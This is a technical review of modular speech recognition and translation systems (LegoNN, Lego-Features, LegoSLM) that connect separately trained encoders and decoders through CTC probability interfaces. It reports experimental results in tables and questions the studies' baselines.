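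Real encoders don't spread their uncertainty evenly. In a test on eight languages, an encoder based on Whisper had a WER of 25.91% on its own. Adding a language model trained only on artificial probabilities raised the WER to 35.54%. Training the language model for one pass on a limited set of real encoder outputs lowered it to 14.67%. Wang and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate the output of a different encoder, OWSM-CTC, and this network produced much more realistic probabilities. When they left Polish out of that network's training, the recogniser's WER on Polish rose from 16.38% to 80.47%, even though the recogniser had still been trained on Polish text and the list of units was unchanged.

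## Reusing a translation decoder for another language and for speech: LegoNN

With LegoNN, Dalmia and colleagues moved decoders between tasks, whereas the encoder swaps on Switchboard stayed within one task. They trained German-to-English translation systems, then connected the decoders to new encoders for Romanian text and English speech, without training the decoders further. They released the work in June 2022 and a revised journal version in July 2023.

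The CTC interface and the two decoder inputs stayed the same, but the new tasks required a shared vocabulary and a way to match the number of steps.

### Matching the number of steps

CTC needs at least one step for every output unit. A translation encoder with one step per input unit can therefore have too few steps, since a German sentence of 10 word pieces may need 14 pieces in English. A speech encoder, by contrast, produces many more steps than the sentence has word pieces, and a decoder from a translation system was never trained on sequences that long.

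Averaging neighbouring steps or copying them changes the length only by whole-number factors. Dalmia and colleagues wanted to allow any ratio, so they built an output length controller into the encoder. It works like this:

1. The first group of transformer blocks processes the input in the usual way and produces T vectors, one per input step.
2. The controller creates K new vectors, where K is T multiplied by a ratio that the designer fixes. At first each new vector contains only a code for its position.
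3. A second group of blocks fills in the new vectors. In every block, each new vector takes in information from the other new vectors and then, through cross-attention, from the T input vectors.
4. The output layer and softmax turn the K finished vectors into K rows of probabilities, which go to the CTC loss and to the decoder.

For translation the ratio was 2, so 10 input pieces gave 20 output steps. For Switchboard the controller divided the length by 1.5 and allowed at most 230 steps.

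The encoder's attention layers can also reorder content, which weakens the objection that CTC cannot handle changes in word order. CTC requires the units to come out in the order of the target sentence, but the content of each unit can come from anywhere in the input. Kasner, Libovický and Helcl (2020), in *Improving Fluency of Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation*, note that a transformer can rearrange its vectors arbitrarily in each layer. A German verb at the end of a clause can therefore determine an early step of the English output. The decoder doesn't have to do all the reordering, although it can still correct the encoder's mistakes.

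### Choosing the vocabulary in advance

For the Romanian experiment, Dalmia and colleagues built a single list of 41,000 word pieces from the combined German-English and Romanian-English training text. For speech, they built a list of 2,000 pieces from the transcripts of Europarl, a collection of recorded debates in the European Parliament, and split the German-English text using this list, which covered all but 0.096% of it. They converted everything to lower case and, for speech, removed the punctuation.

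Because the two word-piece vocabularies differ, the decoders reused for Romanian and for speech must have come from separate German-English systems. In each case the researchers knew the later task when they prepared the vocabulary. A German-English decoder that another team had trained earlier, with its own vocabulary, would not have fitted either encoder.

The size of the list is a compromise between readability and the number of training examples for each entry. In a long list, many entries are whole words, so each step is easy to read and a sentence needs few steps. But many entries will be rare in the training data, and the only 70 hours of Europarl recordings would give a speech encoder few or no examples of many of the 41,000 pieces. A short list gives more examples of each unit, but a sentence then needs more steps and the fragments are harder to read.

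Word fragments also work poorly for translation because CTC predicts the unit at each step independently. If two translations are about equally likely, taking the most probable unit at each step can join the beginning of a word from one to the end of a word from the other. Kasner and colleagues found that repeated and malformed words were among the worst faults of CTC translation, even with a vocabulary of 50,000 entries.

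The kind of unit determines what information the receiver loses. Phonemes don't record spelling, so "their" and "there" look the same. Word pieces don't record pronunciation, so the present and past tense of "read" look the same, as do "Polish" and "polish" if the list is lower-case. In translation, an interface in English units removes distinctions that English doesn't make. German has a familiar and a polite word for "you", and the decoder can't tell which one the speaker used unless other words in the sentence indicate it.

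### The cost on the original tasks

Before reusing any decoder, Dalmia and colleagues measured how much the modular design reduced translation quality in a complete system. They trained English-to-German translators on 4.5 million sentence pairs and tested them on news articles from five different years. They gave the ordinary model six extra encoder blocks to offset the extra layers in the modular models, which improved its score. Averaged over three seeds, the ordinary model scored 28.3 BLEU, the modular model with a weighted-embedding input 27.5, and the one with a ranked-list input 26.9.

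The weighted embedding lost 0.8 points overall, but the loss varied by test set. The modular model was 0.6 points behind on the 2011 set and 0.5 behind on the 2012 set, but 1.3 to 1.6 points behind on the 2014, 2015 and 2016 sets.

The modular speech recognisers matched the ordinary one on Switchboard and did slightly worse on CallHome (an error rate of 18.2% against 18.0%). The difference is probably so small because a recording has essentially one correct transcript, whereas a sentence has many good translations. An encoder that scores each step independently can identify the sounds or spellings in a recording quite well, but it can't ensure that its scores at different steps favour the same translation.

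The translation modules, too, were interchangeable only with a CTC loss on the encoder. The weighted-embedding models had these BLEU scores on the 2014 test set, before and after a swap with another training run:

| Model | Own encoder | New encoder |
|---|---|---|
| With CTC loss | 29.2 | 28.7 |
| Without CTC loss | 29.2 | 0.0 |

The two models performed equally well before the swap, which suggests that grounding the units did not reduce performance in this setting. The model without CTC also had no length controller, but that is unlikely to explain the collapse, since a length controller does not affect which unit stands for which word.

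### A German-English decoder with new encoders

For the main experiments, Dalmia and colleagues trained the German-English systems on 7.4 million sentence pairs. They trained a Romanian encoder on 610,000 sentence pairs and a speech encoder on the Europarl recordings, both with the CTC loss alone and no decoder. Then they connected each new encoder to a German-English decoder. The next table compares these combined systems with ordinary models trained from scratch on the Romanian or Europarl data. A GPU hour is one hour of computation on one graphics processor.

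| System | Romanian-English, BLEU | GPU hours | Europarl speech, WER | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder and decoder | 34.0 | 144 | 18.4% | 22 |
| New encoder alone | 30.7 | 120 | 19.5% | 13 |
| New encoder, reused decoder with ranked list | 33.0 | 120 | 22.8% | 13 |
| New encoder, reused decoder with weighted embedding | 35.0 | 120 | 18.4% | 13 |

With the weighted-embedding input, the reused decoder beat the ordinary Romanian model by one BLEU point and matched the ordinary speech recogniser. The speech result is more surprising, because the decoder had received only the output of an encoder for written German and had never trained on the kinds of mistakes that come from misrecognising sounds.

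With the ranked-list input, the decoder helped the Romanian encoder, but the speech encoder made fewer errors without it. Dalmia and colleagues attribute this to the length of the list, which can't be changed after the decoder is trained. Their English-German models used lists of 200 units, compared with 10 on Switchboard. A long list makes sense in translation, where a dozen words may all be reasonable choices. A speech encoder often gives one unit nearly all the probability, and then most of a long list is noise. The ranked-list input omits the probabilities that would distinguish these cases, whereas a weighted average gives unlikely units little weight.

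The modular systems also took 17% less computing time for Romanian and 41% less for Europarl. These figures exclude the training of the German-English systems, so the saving is real only for a team that already has a suitable decoder or plans to use one decoder for many tasks.

### Encoders trained on little data

A reused decoder should help most when data for the new encoder are scarce. Dalmia and colleagues tested this on Switchboard by training encoders on 10% and 30% of its 300 hours and connecting them to decoders trained on all 300 hours. The table gives the WER on Switchboard first and CallHome second.

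| Data for the encoder | Ordinary model | Encoder alone | Reused decoder, ranked list | Reused decoder, weighted embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 129.7 / 136.6 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 40.7 / 59.6 | 42.2 / 63.4 |
| 30% | 20.4 / 37.1 | 25.4 / 43.8 | 17.5 / 34.5 | 18.5 / 34.7 |

With 30 hours of speech, the ordinary model failed, producing more errors than the reference had words. The reused decoder removed about 40% of the encoder's errors on Switchboard, but the resulting recogniser still got two words in five wrong, which is too many for it to be of much use. With 90 hours, the modular systems beat the ordinary model by two to three points.

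The comparison gives the modular systems an advantage, because their decoders had trained on the full 300 hours, including the transcripts that the researchers withheld from the ordinary model. It shows how much reusing a good decoder can help somebody who has little speech data, but not that a modular design learns more from the same data. The ranked list came out slightly ahead here, though it failed on Europarl. The obvious difference is that here the decoder stayed with the task it had trained on.

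### A recogniser from three training runs

A system can have more than one readable interface. Dalmia and colleagues divided the speech encoder into a phoneme recogniser and a pronunciation model that turns phonemes into word pieces. The complete recogniser then has three modules:

- The phoneme recogniser converts sound into a row of phoneme probabilities at each step.
- The pronunciation model combines these rows through a weighted-embedding input with a window of five steps, and converts them into probabilities for word pieces.
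- The decoder writes the final text.

When such modules train together, every interface has its own CTC loss. For M modules, of which the last is the decoder, the total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{decoder}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M-1} L_{\text{CTC}}^{(i)}$$

Each CTC loss compares one module's output with the target sentence written in that module's units. For the phoneme interface, a program generated the target phonemes from the written transcripts, so nobody had to label the sounds by hand.

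The researchers then assembled a recogniser for Europarl, without further training, from modules trained on three different datasets. A system trained on TED-LIUM, a collection of recorded TED talks, had a WER of 26.7% on the Europarl test. Replacing its phoneme recogniser with one trained on Europarl lowered the WER to 20.5%. Then adding a decoder from a German-English translation system lowered it to 19.0%, 0.6 points worse than the ordinary Europarl recogniser.

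Engineers can use the intermediate scores to decide which module to improve first. Changing the phoneme recogniser removed 6.2 points of error, so most of the TED-LIUM system's difficulty with parliamentary speech came from identifying the sounds.

The weighted-embedding input lets gradients pass through all the modules, so a team with more computing time can also fine-tune the whole assembled system. About 4,000 training steps improved the Romanian translator from 35.0 to 35.5 BLEU. Around 20,000 steps on Europarl lowered the WER of the two-module recogniser from 18.4% to 16.1%, and that of the three-module recogniser from 19.0% to 14.8%. The three-module recogniser presumably gained more because its pronunciation model had learned from additional speech. However, fine-tuning lets the modules adapt to each other again, so a tuned module may work less well in other systems than it did before.

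### Phonemes as an interface in later recognisers

Later research shows how much information can be lost when the interface passes only one string of phonemes. In *LLM-based phoneme-to-grapheme for phoneme-based speech recognition*, Ma, Bi and colleagues (2025) connected a phoneme recogniser to mT5, a language model trained on text in 101 languages. They froze the recogniser and fine-tuned mT5 to turn the phonemes into written Polish or German.

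Their design rests on the assumption that the text depends on the sound only through the phonemes. With x for the recording, h for a phoneme sequence and y for the text,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{h} p(h \mid x)\, p(y \mid h)$$

The sum runs over all possible phoneme sequences. A simple cascade keeps only the most probable one, which gave Ma and colleagues a word error rate of 5.71% for Polish and 14.76% for German. When they let the recogniser pass on eight candidate sequences and weighted the language model's results by the probability of each candidate, the error rates fell to 4.01% and 13.44%. But training with the 32 most probable sequences at once raised the Polish error rate to 16.55%.

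Both versions use ordinary phonemes as the interface, so the damage in the simple cascade came from discarding the recogniser's uncertainty. LegoNN's pronunciation model avoids this because it receives the probabilities of all phonemes at every step. But a person can check eight phoneme strings more easily than several hundred rows of probabilities.

A phoneme interface also lets languages share a recogniser. In *Advancing LLM-based phoneme-to-grapheme for multilingual speech recognition*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) used one phoneme recogniser for ten languages. To turn its output into text, they compared a fine-tuned language model, Qwen3-4B, with the classical method, which looks up words in a pronunciation dictionary for each language and chooses between them using statistics on short word sequences.

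Dong and colleagues lowered the language model's average WER from 10.56% to 7.61% by training it on the recogniser's faulty phoneme sequences as well as correct ones, and by repeating examples from the smaller languages. The dictionary method still had a better average, 6.56%, but the difference between the methods varied with the amount of training speech. The language model did better in English, which had 2,227 hours (7.95% against 8.80%), and worse in Tatar, which had 21 hours (13.25% against 6.92%). A written dictionary gives a module correct spellings that it would otherwise have to learn from examples. A designer can add one only because the interface consists of phonemes, an advantage of readable units that was not tested in the LegoNN experiments.

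### Did the modular design or the extra data help?

Dalmia and colleagues write that the reused decoder matches or beats the ordinary models. In the Romanian comparison, however, the decoder had learned English from 7.4 million sentence pairs, about twelve times the 610,000 available for the ordinary model, and no baseline was trained on the larger collection.

The LegoNN study's baseline of 34.0 BLEU is sound. *Fully Non-autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu and Kong, 2020) reports 34.05 for an ordinary translation model trained on the same Romanian data. So the modular system did beat a model that was good for its size and data. It is unclear whether it would beat an ordinary model that also had the German-English data. A team could, for example, train one model on both language pairs, or train one on German-English and then fine-tune it on Romanian. Either might well score above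 35.0, but it would need training that the modular system avoids.

The speech comparison has the same weakness. The ordinary Europarl recogniser learned English from the transcripts of 70 hours of speech, while the reused decoder needed millions of sentences to match it. The decoder's training data, the standard German-English set for the 2019 translation contest, also includes written proceedings of the European Parliament, so the decoder probably trained on text very similar to the test speeches, and perhaps on a few of the same debates.

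Comparing the new encoder alone with the same encoder plus the reused decoder gives cleaner evidence, because the gains don't depend on the baseline. Adding the decoder improved the Romanian score by 4.3 BLEU points and lowered the error rate in speech by 1.1 percentage points. These gains show that a decoder can use the output of an encoder it wasn't trained with, even in a new task.

The claim of reuse without fine-tuning also needs some qualification. In every experiment, the decoder still produced English, and the researchers trained a new encoder for the new task on labelled data. Reuse saved them from training a new decoder, but for Romanian, training the encoder alone took 83% of the computing time needed to train a complete model.

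### A plain language model instead of a decoder

A separate language model might help a new encoder as much as a reused decoder does, and it needs no training on CTC output.

When Dalmia and colleagues compared the decoder with the language model on Switchboard, the decoder gave an error rate 0.7 points lower, but the language model achieved more than three quarters of the decoder's improvement over the encoder alone. The same was true on CallHome, where the encoder's error rate of 24.1% fell to 19.4% with the language model and to 18.2% with the decoder.

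The researchers did not repeat the comparison for translation, where they expected a language model to fall further behind because a translation encoder leaves much more to correct. The same test would be useful for the reused decoders. If a language model trained on the English half of the 7.4 million sentence pairs improved the Romanian encoder as much as the reused decoder did, most of the benefit would come from exposure to English text rather than from the decoder's training on the interface.

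Kasner and colleagues provide some evidence from translation. They built an English-to-German translator with a CTC output and no decoder like LegoNN's. Taking the most likely unit at each step scored 21.67 BLEU on the 2015 test set, and comparing many possible sentences by CTC probability alone scored 22.17. Adding a simple language model, which scores sequences of up to five units, raised the result to 25.12, and two corrections for sentences of the wrong length raised it to 26.03. An ordinary translation model trained on the same data scored 30.23. The language model therefore closed a good part of the gap in translation too, but more than four points remained even with the length corrections. This agrees with the expectation that translation depends more on a trained decoder.

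### What a reader of the interface misses

The simplest way to read a LegoNN encoder's output is to collapse its most likely units into text. For the English-German model with the weighted-embedding input, this text scored 18.4 BLEU, while the complete system scored 27.5. Someone who checks the interface this way therefore reads a much worse translation than the one the system produces.

This encoder is weak compared with other CTC translation models. In *End-to-End Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation with Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Libovický and Helcl, 2018), CTC models typically reached 80–90% of an ordinary model's BLEU score. LegoNN's English-German encoder reached about 65%, although its Romanian encoder reached 90%.

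The nine-point gap includes both the information that passes through the interface unseen and the contribution of the decoder's own model of German, and the two are hard to separate.

The difficulty comes from CTC's independent choices. Suppose an encoder translates the German "Vielen Dank", and its training data contain "thank you" and "many thanks" equally often. A simplified version of its output would be:

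| Step | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | thank (0.5) | many (0.5) |
| 2 | you (0.5) | thanks (0.5) |

Someone who reads one unit per step could end up with "thank thanks" or "many you". A decoder writes "thank" and uses that choice to continue with "you". This requires both the probabilities, which include "you" as an option, and training from which the decoder has learned that "you" often follows "thank". Because neither is enough alone, no fixed share of the improvement can be attributed to information a reader missed.

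The ranked-list decoder receives only the names of units in order, without their probabilities, and it still scored 26.9 BLEU. The exact probabilities can therefore account for little of the gap. Most of what the decoder needs is in the list of alternatives, and every alternative has a readable name. The list is hard for a person to read because of its length. With 200 units per step and two steps per input unit, a sentence of 30 word pieces produces 12,000 entries.

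Better training could also make the most likely units more informative. Gu and Kong trained CTC translators on the output of an ordinary translation model instead of human translations. A model tends to translate similar sentences in similar ways, so the encoder has fewer competing versions to mix up. Combined with several other techniques, this gave 27.49 BLEU from English to German, about the same as the 27.48 of the ordinary model that produced the training translations. Such an encoder might make LegoNN's interface much more readable, but it would need an ordinary translation model first, and the interface would then reflect that model's translation habits.

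### Replications and later uses

No other group appears to have published a replication of the Romanian or Europarl experiment, so the evidence for reuse across tasks comes from a single team. Later systems adopted parts of the design. Botros and colleagues used ranked lists to make speech encoders interchangeable within speech recognition, and *LegoSLM* (2025) connected CTC probabilities to a large language model.

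In LegoNN, the receiver learns from the output of a real encoder. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether this is necessary in *TASU*, where they trained the receiving side on text alone, using the artificial CTC probabilities that Wang and colleagues later extended to eight languages. Their receiver was a frozen language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a small trainable network that converted the probabilities into the model's input.

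Peng and colleagues also had to match the lengths of speech and text. They used a fixed rule instead of a trained length controller. The rule deletes every step where the blank has a probability above 0.9 and averages neighbouring steps with the same most likely unit, which made the sequences nearly six times shorter. Without the rule, the receiver trained on text had an error rate above 100% on real speech, so the shared vocabulary only worked when the lengths matched too.

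With the rule, the system had a WER of 4.57% on the easier part of LibriSpeech (a collection of audiobook recordings) and 9.90% on the harder part, although the receiving side had never trained on speech. The same design trained on real CTC output had WERs of 3.13% and 8.59%. The gap was wider on TED talks, which neither version had trained on, where the text-only system had a WER of 19.36% and the one trained on CTC output had 14.61%. Adding transcripts of recorded presentations to the artificial training data lowered the text-only system's WER on the TED talks to 13.23%.

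## Adding a discrete output to an existing speech encoder: Lego-Features

Dalmia and colleagues trained their modular encoders with the CTC loss from the start. A company that already runs a speech recogniser may prefer to keep its encoder and let other systems use it too. In 2023, Botros and colleagues at Google considered this problem for systems such as those that detect sentiment in speech or translate languages with few recordings. If such systems receive the encoder's hidden vectors, each retraining of the encoder means retraining all of them. Botros and colleagues therefore gave the encoder a second, discrete output, called Lego-Features.

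### The recipe

1. Take the encoder of a finished recogniser and freeze it. Google's had 14 Conformer blocks, which are transformer blocks with an extra layer that combines neighbouring time steps.
2. Add three more blocks, called the exporter, and an output layer for 4,096 word pieces. Train only these new parts, using the CTC loss on transcripts.
3. At every frame (one time step of the encoder's output), sort the word pieces by score and export the index numbers of the top 12, in order. The scores themselves stay behind, as in the ranked-list input of 2019.
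4. In the receiving system, look up a newly learned embedding of 32 numbers for each index and join the 12 embeddings into one vector of 384 numbers. Three further blocks, the importer, prepare these vectors for the decoder. Only the receiving system trains at this stage.

The original recogniser keeps its accuracy and speed, because nothing in it changes. If the company later retrains the encoder, it also has to train a new exporter, but the receiving systems can stay as they are. Botros and colleagues started from a finished encoder partly because training a modular encoder from scratch with CTC alone didn't give the best results.

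Lego-Features were tested with two kinds of decoder. A recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T) decoder outputs text while the person is still speaking, predicting each word piece from the audio so far and the pieces it has already output. A second-pass decoder runs after the utterance ends and can use any part of it at every step.

### Swap tests with the streaming decoder

For the swap test, Botros and colleagues retrained the whole sending side, including the base encoder, from new random weights and connected it to the old decoder. The main test set was 10,000 Google voice searches averaging 5.5 seconds. They also trained a decoder on LibriSpeech audiobooks, using features from the encoder they had trained on Google's data. The table gives the WER before and after each swap.

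| Decoder's input | Test set | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors | Voice searches | 6.4% | 99% |
| Discrete features | Voice searches | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Discrete features | LibriSpeech, easier part | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| Discrete features | LibriSpeech, harder part | 10.0% | 10.3% |

The drop from 6.4% to 5.6% before any swap is not evidence that discrete units improve recognition, because the modular system also has more parameters (207 million instead of 146 million) and its encoder uses more of the sound that follows each moment (up to 1.44 seconds instead of 0.9). Using more of the following sound means a longer delay in a streaming recogniser. Botros and colleagues don't use the two figures to rank the systems.

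The perfect result on voice searches is also easier to achieve than it looks. Collapsing the exporter's top-ranked word pieces into text, with no decoder, gave a WER of 5.5%. The streaming decoder did not improve on this, so a decoder that just copied the top-ranked piece would probably have passed the swap test too. The top-ranked pieces do give a human reader a transcript as accurate as the decoder's, which was far from true of LegoNN's English-German translations.

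The test was harder for the LibriSpeech decoder because it was trained on different speech than the encoder. Its accuracy fell slightly, by 0.2 and 0.3 points.

However, as in the Switchboard tests, both encoders were trained on the same data. Here, larger teacher recognisers also produced the transcripts, which may have made the encoders' rankings more alike than those of encoders from two different companies.

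### Candidate transcripts as an interface

Google already had a readable interface between two modules. In *Deliberation Model Based Two-Pass End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Hu, Sainath and colleagues, 2020), a streaming recogniser outputs up to eight transcripts, and a second-pass decoder uses them to produce a better one. For one voice search, the recogniser output "Weather in London Nevada", and the second-pass decoder changed "London" to "Lund". The attention weights showed that the decoder drew on "Nevada" when it made the correction.

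The second decoder can also receive the encoder's hidden vectors, which these papers call audio features. The first recogniser had a WER of 6.7%. A second pass lowered it to 6.1% with either the transcripts or the audio features alone, and to 5.4% with both.

Botros and colleagues compared this interface with the discrete features by training a second-pass decoder on each, then replacing the sending side with a retrained copy.

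| Input of the second-pass decoder | Original sender | Retrained sender |
|---|---|---|
| Eight candidate transcripts | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Eight candidate transcripts and audio features | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Discrete features | 5.1% | 5.1% |

Before the swap, the discrete features were better than the transcripts alone and only 0.1 points worse than transcripts with audio features. This decoder also improved on the exporter's own output (5.5%), so it did more than copy the top-ranked pieces, and its performance still did not drop after the swap.

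The second row shows the usual failure, in which the hidden vectors do not fit the decoder. The error rate probably stayed well below 99% because the decoder could still use the transcripts.

The first row is surprising because the number of errors rose by a sixth, even though the interface is plain text, which people can read and check, and the new recogniser differed from the old one only in its training run. Botros and colleagues don't report the retrained recogniser's own error rate, so part of the rise could come from a slightly worse first pass. However, the discrete features also came from a retrained encoder and showed no loss.

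The transcripts are easier to read than the discrete features but harder to exchange. A person can compare eight short transcripts in a few seconds, whereas the discrete features of a 343-frame utterance, the length used in the speed comparison, consist of 4,116 index numbers.

The discrete features are a more computationally efficient input than the transcripts. Eight transcripts, each padded to 120 word pieces, make a sequence of 960 steps, nearly three times as long as the 343 frames of discrete features. The first recogniser must also generate its candidate transcripts one word piece at a time, which takes up to 216 milliseconds per utterance, whereas the exporter can process many frames in parallel.

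### Label bias

Botros and colleagues tentatively suggest that the transcripts failed because of label bias. This is a weakness of models that make a series of choices and, at each one, divide a total probability of 1 among the options. Hannun (2019), in *The Label Bias Problem*, explains it with a model that labels each word of a sentence as an article, noun or verb, based on that word and the previous label.

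Suppose the model's input is "cat sat". The correct labels are noun and verb, but "cat" nearly always came after an article in training, so the model has little evidence for how to label it at the start of a sentence. It gives every label for "cat" a low score before turning the scores into probabilities.

| Labels | Raw scores | Sum | Probabilities | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article, noun | 5 and 21 | 26 | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.27 |
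| Noun, verb | 3 and 100 | 103 | 0.1 and 1.0 | 0.10 |

The correct labels have a much higher raw score, because "sat" is very strong evidence for a verb after a noun, but they have a lower probability. Converting the scores for "cat" into probabilities turned a slight preference between two poor options into odds of nine to one and hid the model's uncertainty. The second word can't correct this, because each new word multiplies the sequence's probability by at most 1 and so can never raise it.

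A streaming recogniser is especially vulnerable to this because it makes early choices before it has received the rest of the sound. For example, on the search about Nevada, one recogniser might give "London" a probability of 0.9 and "Lund" 0.1, while a copy from another training run gives them 0.6 and 0.4. In the first recogniser, the later word "Nevada" cannot raise the probability of "Lund" above 0.1. Its list may contain eight versions of the sentence with "London", while the copy's list contains both towns. A second decoder trained on the first recogniser's lists has learned to correct mistakes that occur in different proportions in the copy's lists.

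CTC avoids label bias because it scores each step independently, so the way the model divides probability among later outputs can't favor an earlier choice. *CTC Alignments Improve Autoregressive Translation* (Yan, Dalmia and colleagues, 2022) lists this as one reason CTC scores can help an ordinary decoder. In its experiments, combining the two improved translation even when the CTC model alone had a BLEU score 28% lower than the decoder's.

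There is good evidence that label bias harms streaming recognisers. In *Global Normalization for Streaming Speech Recognition in a Modular Framework*, Variani, Wu and colleagues (2022) built recognisers that turn scores into probabilities only once, over whole transcripts. On LibriSpeech, this closed more than half of the accuracy gap between streaming recognisers and those that process the full recording first.

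That result concerns accuracy, however, and doesn't show that two recognisers with label bias make *different* mistakes, as the explanation requires. Botros and colleagues did not test this, though they could have done so fairly directly. To evaluate the exporter, they had run a search over its CTC output that kept 16 candidate transcripts. They could have trained a second-pass decoder on those lists and then swapped the encoder. If the swap had worked, label bias would be a likely cause, whereas a failure would have suggested that the cause was more likely the use of lists at all.

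### What a receiver learns from a list

Experiments at the University of Cambridge point towards the lists. In *Adapting an Unadaptable ASR System* (ASR is automatic speech recognition), Ma, Qian and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model T5 to write a corrected transcript from Whisper's ten best candidates for LibriSpeech recordings. They then gave it candidates from a different recogniser, a transducer trained only on LibriSpeech. Their follow-up, *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024), adds a corrector trained on the transducer's own lists. The table gives the transducer's WER on the easier and harder parts of LibriSpeech.

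| Correction | Easier part | Harder part |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79% | 6.90% |
| Corrector trained on the transducer's lists | 2.54% | 6.37% |
| Corrector trained on Whisper's lists | 3.86% | 7.72% |
| Corrector trained on Whisper's lists, choosing only among the ten candidates | 2.62% | 6.65% |
| Corrector trained on Whisper's top transcript alone | 2.78% | 6.92% |

The corrector did more harm than good when it was given another recogniser's lists. Botros and colleagues found the same effect, but this result is on public data and with a different kind of receiver. The change of recogniser is also bigger than theirs, because the two recognisers differ in design and training data as well as in their starting weights.

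The last row shows that single transcripts did no harm but brought no real benefit. The list caused the problem. Among other things, the corrector had learned the order of the candidates, even though the input contained no explicit ranks. When Ma, Qian and colleagues shuffled Whisper's own lists, the WER on the easier part rose from 2.90% to 3.31%, and reversing them raised it to 3.50%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had not been fine-tuned on such lists, did about equally well with any order.

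Lists also differ in variety. Without punctuation, Whisper's candidates were often duplicates, while the transducer's were nearly all different. A corrector trained on lists whose candidates mostly agree may treat ordinary disagreement as a sign of serious error. Order and variety are properties of the whole list and can't be seen in any single sentence, so they can act as a hidden signal between two modules, much like the tiny probabilities that the log-probability decoders of 2019 came to depend on.

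This explanation is compatible with label bias, which could be one reason why lists differ. In these tests, one corrector could serve several recognisers only when the system had to pick one of the ten candidates and based its choice on both the corrector's probability and the recogniser's own. This qualifies both Ma, Qian and colleagues' description of their correctors as "plug-and-play" and the citation of their work in *LegoSLM* as evidence for such reuse.

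### Index numbers without names

The discrete features are also less readable than a transcript because the receiver gets only numbers, without the word piece that each one stands for. Botros and colleagues initialized the receiver's embeddings randomly, and it learned from its training data which text tends to go with, say, index 212. The receiver would work just as well if the whole vocabulary were renumbered before training, provided that every encoder used the new numbering.

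Grounding therefore serves here to make separately trained encoders agree on what each index means, not to explain the units to the receiver. Each encoder learns from transcripts that index 212 stands for a particular word piece, so a second encoder can use the index in the same way while sharing only the vocabulary with the first. The names of the word pieces still matter to people and to a receiver trained only on text.

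Every receiver in the Google study produced transcripts, so the study did not test whether the features suit the other tasks that motivated it. Translation seems a reasonable candidate, given LegoNN's results. Sentiment detection is more doubtful, because word pieces lose most of the tone of voice. Botros and colleagues propose testing the features on translation and language understanding, and trying exporters that use phonemes or letters instead of word pieces.

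## Connecting speech encoders to a large language model through its own vocabulary: LegoSLM

Unlike the receivers in the Google study, a large language model already has a learned embedding for every word piece in its vocabulary, and *LegoSLM* uses those embeddings to build the interface. Rao Ma and three researchers at Google DeepMind released it in May 2025. (Ma was an intern from Cambridge, and had earlier led the experiments there on correcting Whisper's candidate transcripts.)

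### How speech reaches the language model

The speech encoder is USM, which has 300 million parameters and learned from multilingual YouTube recordings without transcripts. The language model is Gemma 2B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 word pieces. The researchers connected the two as follows:

1. They added an output layer to USM that scores every one of Gemma's word pieces plus the blank, and trained the encoder with the CTC loss on transcribed speech.
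2. They froze the encoder. At each time step, they averaged Gemma's own embeddings, weighted by the encoder's probabilities.
3. They gave Gemma these averages in the place where it normally receives the embeddings of typed text, and fine-tuned it to write the transcript.

The averaging works like the weighted-embedding input of 2019, except that Gemma's embeddings come from its training on text, whereas the 2019 decoders learned theirs from scratch. If the encoder gives "tea" a probability of 1, Gemma gets the same vector it would get if somebody typed "tea". If the encoder gives "tea" 0.7 and "tee" 0.3, Gemma gets a point between the two vectors, and ordinary text never produces such a point.

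That is presumably why Gemma needs fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the researchers gave Gemma the speech input and the correct transcript so far, and checked how often it predicted the next word piece correctly. It was right 87% of the time when the speech input was ten candidate transcripts, about 26% of the time with averaged embeddings, and never with hidden vectors. Even the 26% may come partly from the preceding words, which often make the next one easy to guess. After fine-tuning, all three versions reached at least 97%.

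The fine-tuning changed all of Gemma's weights, including the embeddings. When the researchers froze the embeddings and trained only the other weights, the word error rate rose from 5.6% to 5.8%. Gemma can therefore learn to use the averages while each word piece keeps its original vector.

### Why the blank gets less weight

Gemma has no word piece for the blank, so the researchers added a randomly initialized embedding for it. Because CTC encoders assign most steps to the blank, a plain average usually consists almost entirely of that embedding.

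A second version of the system subtracts ln 10,000, or about 9.2, from the blank's score before the softmax, which divides the blank's weight by 10,000 relative to every other unit. Suppose the encoder gives the blank 0.99, "tea" 0.008 and "tee" 0.002. The subtraction changes these weights to about 0.01, 0.79 and 0.20. "Tea" is still four times as likely as "tee", but the two now have nearly all the weight. If the encoder instead gives the blank 0.99999, the blank keeps a weight of 0.91, so a clear silence can still look different from speech.

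Suppressing the blank lowered the error rate from 6.1% to 5.6%, but it also makes the interface harder to check by eye. People usually read a CTC output by deleting the blanks, which also removes the low-probability alternatives at those positions. Gemma now receives these alternatives at close to full weight.

### Hidden vectors, probabilities and transcripts compared

To compare interfaces, the researchers trained several systems on 44,660 hours of English audiobooks from the Multilingual LibriSpeech collection. The table gives the WER on that collection's English test set and on the harder part of the original LibriSpeech.

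| What Gemma receives | Multilingual LibriSpeech, English | LibriSpeech, harder part |
|---|---|---|
| (Encoder alone, without Gemma) | 8.9% | 6.8% |
| Best transcript | 8.9% | 8.0% |
| Ten candidate transcripts | 7.8% | 5.7% |
| Probabilities | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Probabilities, blank suppressed | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| Hidden vectors, encoder frozen | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Hidden vectors, encoder trained too | 5.2% | 4.8% |

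Giving Gemma a single transcript did not help, probably because a transcript doesn't show which words are doubtful. Giving Gemma the probabilities removed more than a third of the encoder's errors, mostly wrong words rather than missing or extra ones.

*LegoSLM* describes its accuracy as comparable to that of hidden vectors, which is true when the encoder stays frozen in both systems. End-to-end training, which also adapts the encoder to Gemma, was 0.4 points better on both test sets. The gap was wider with other training data. With 49,000 hours from a mix of public English datasets, the error rates on the harder part of LibriSpeech were 4.6% for probabilities and 3.4% for end-to-end training. With only the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, the error rates on the Multilingual LibriSpeech test were 10.5% for probabilities and 8.5% for end-to-end training.

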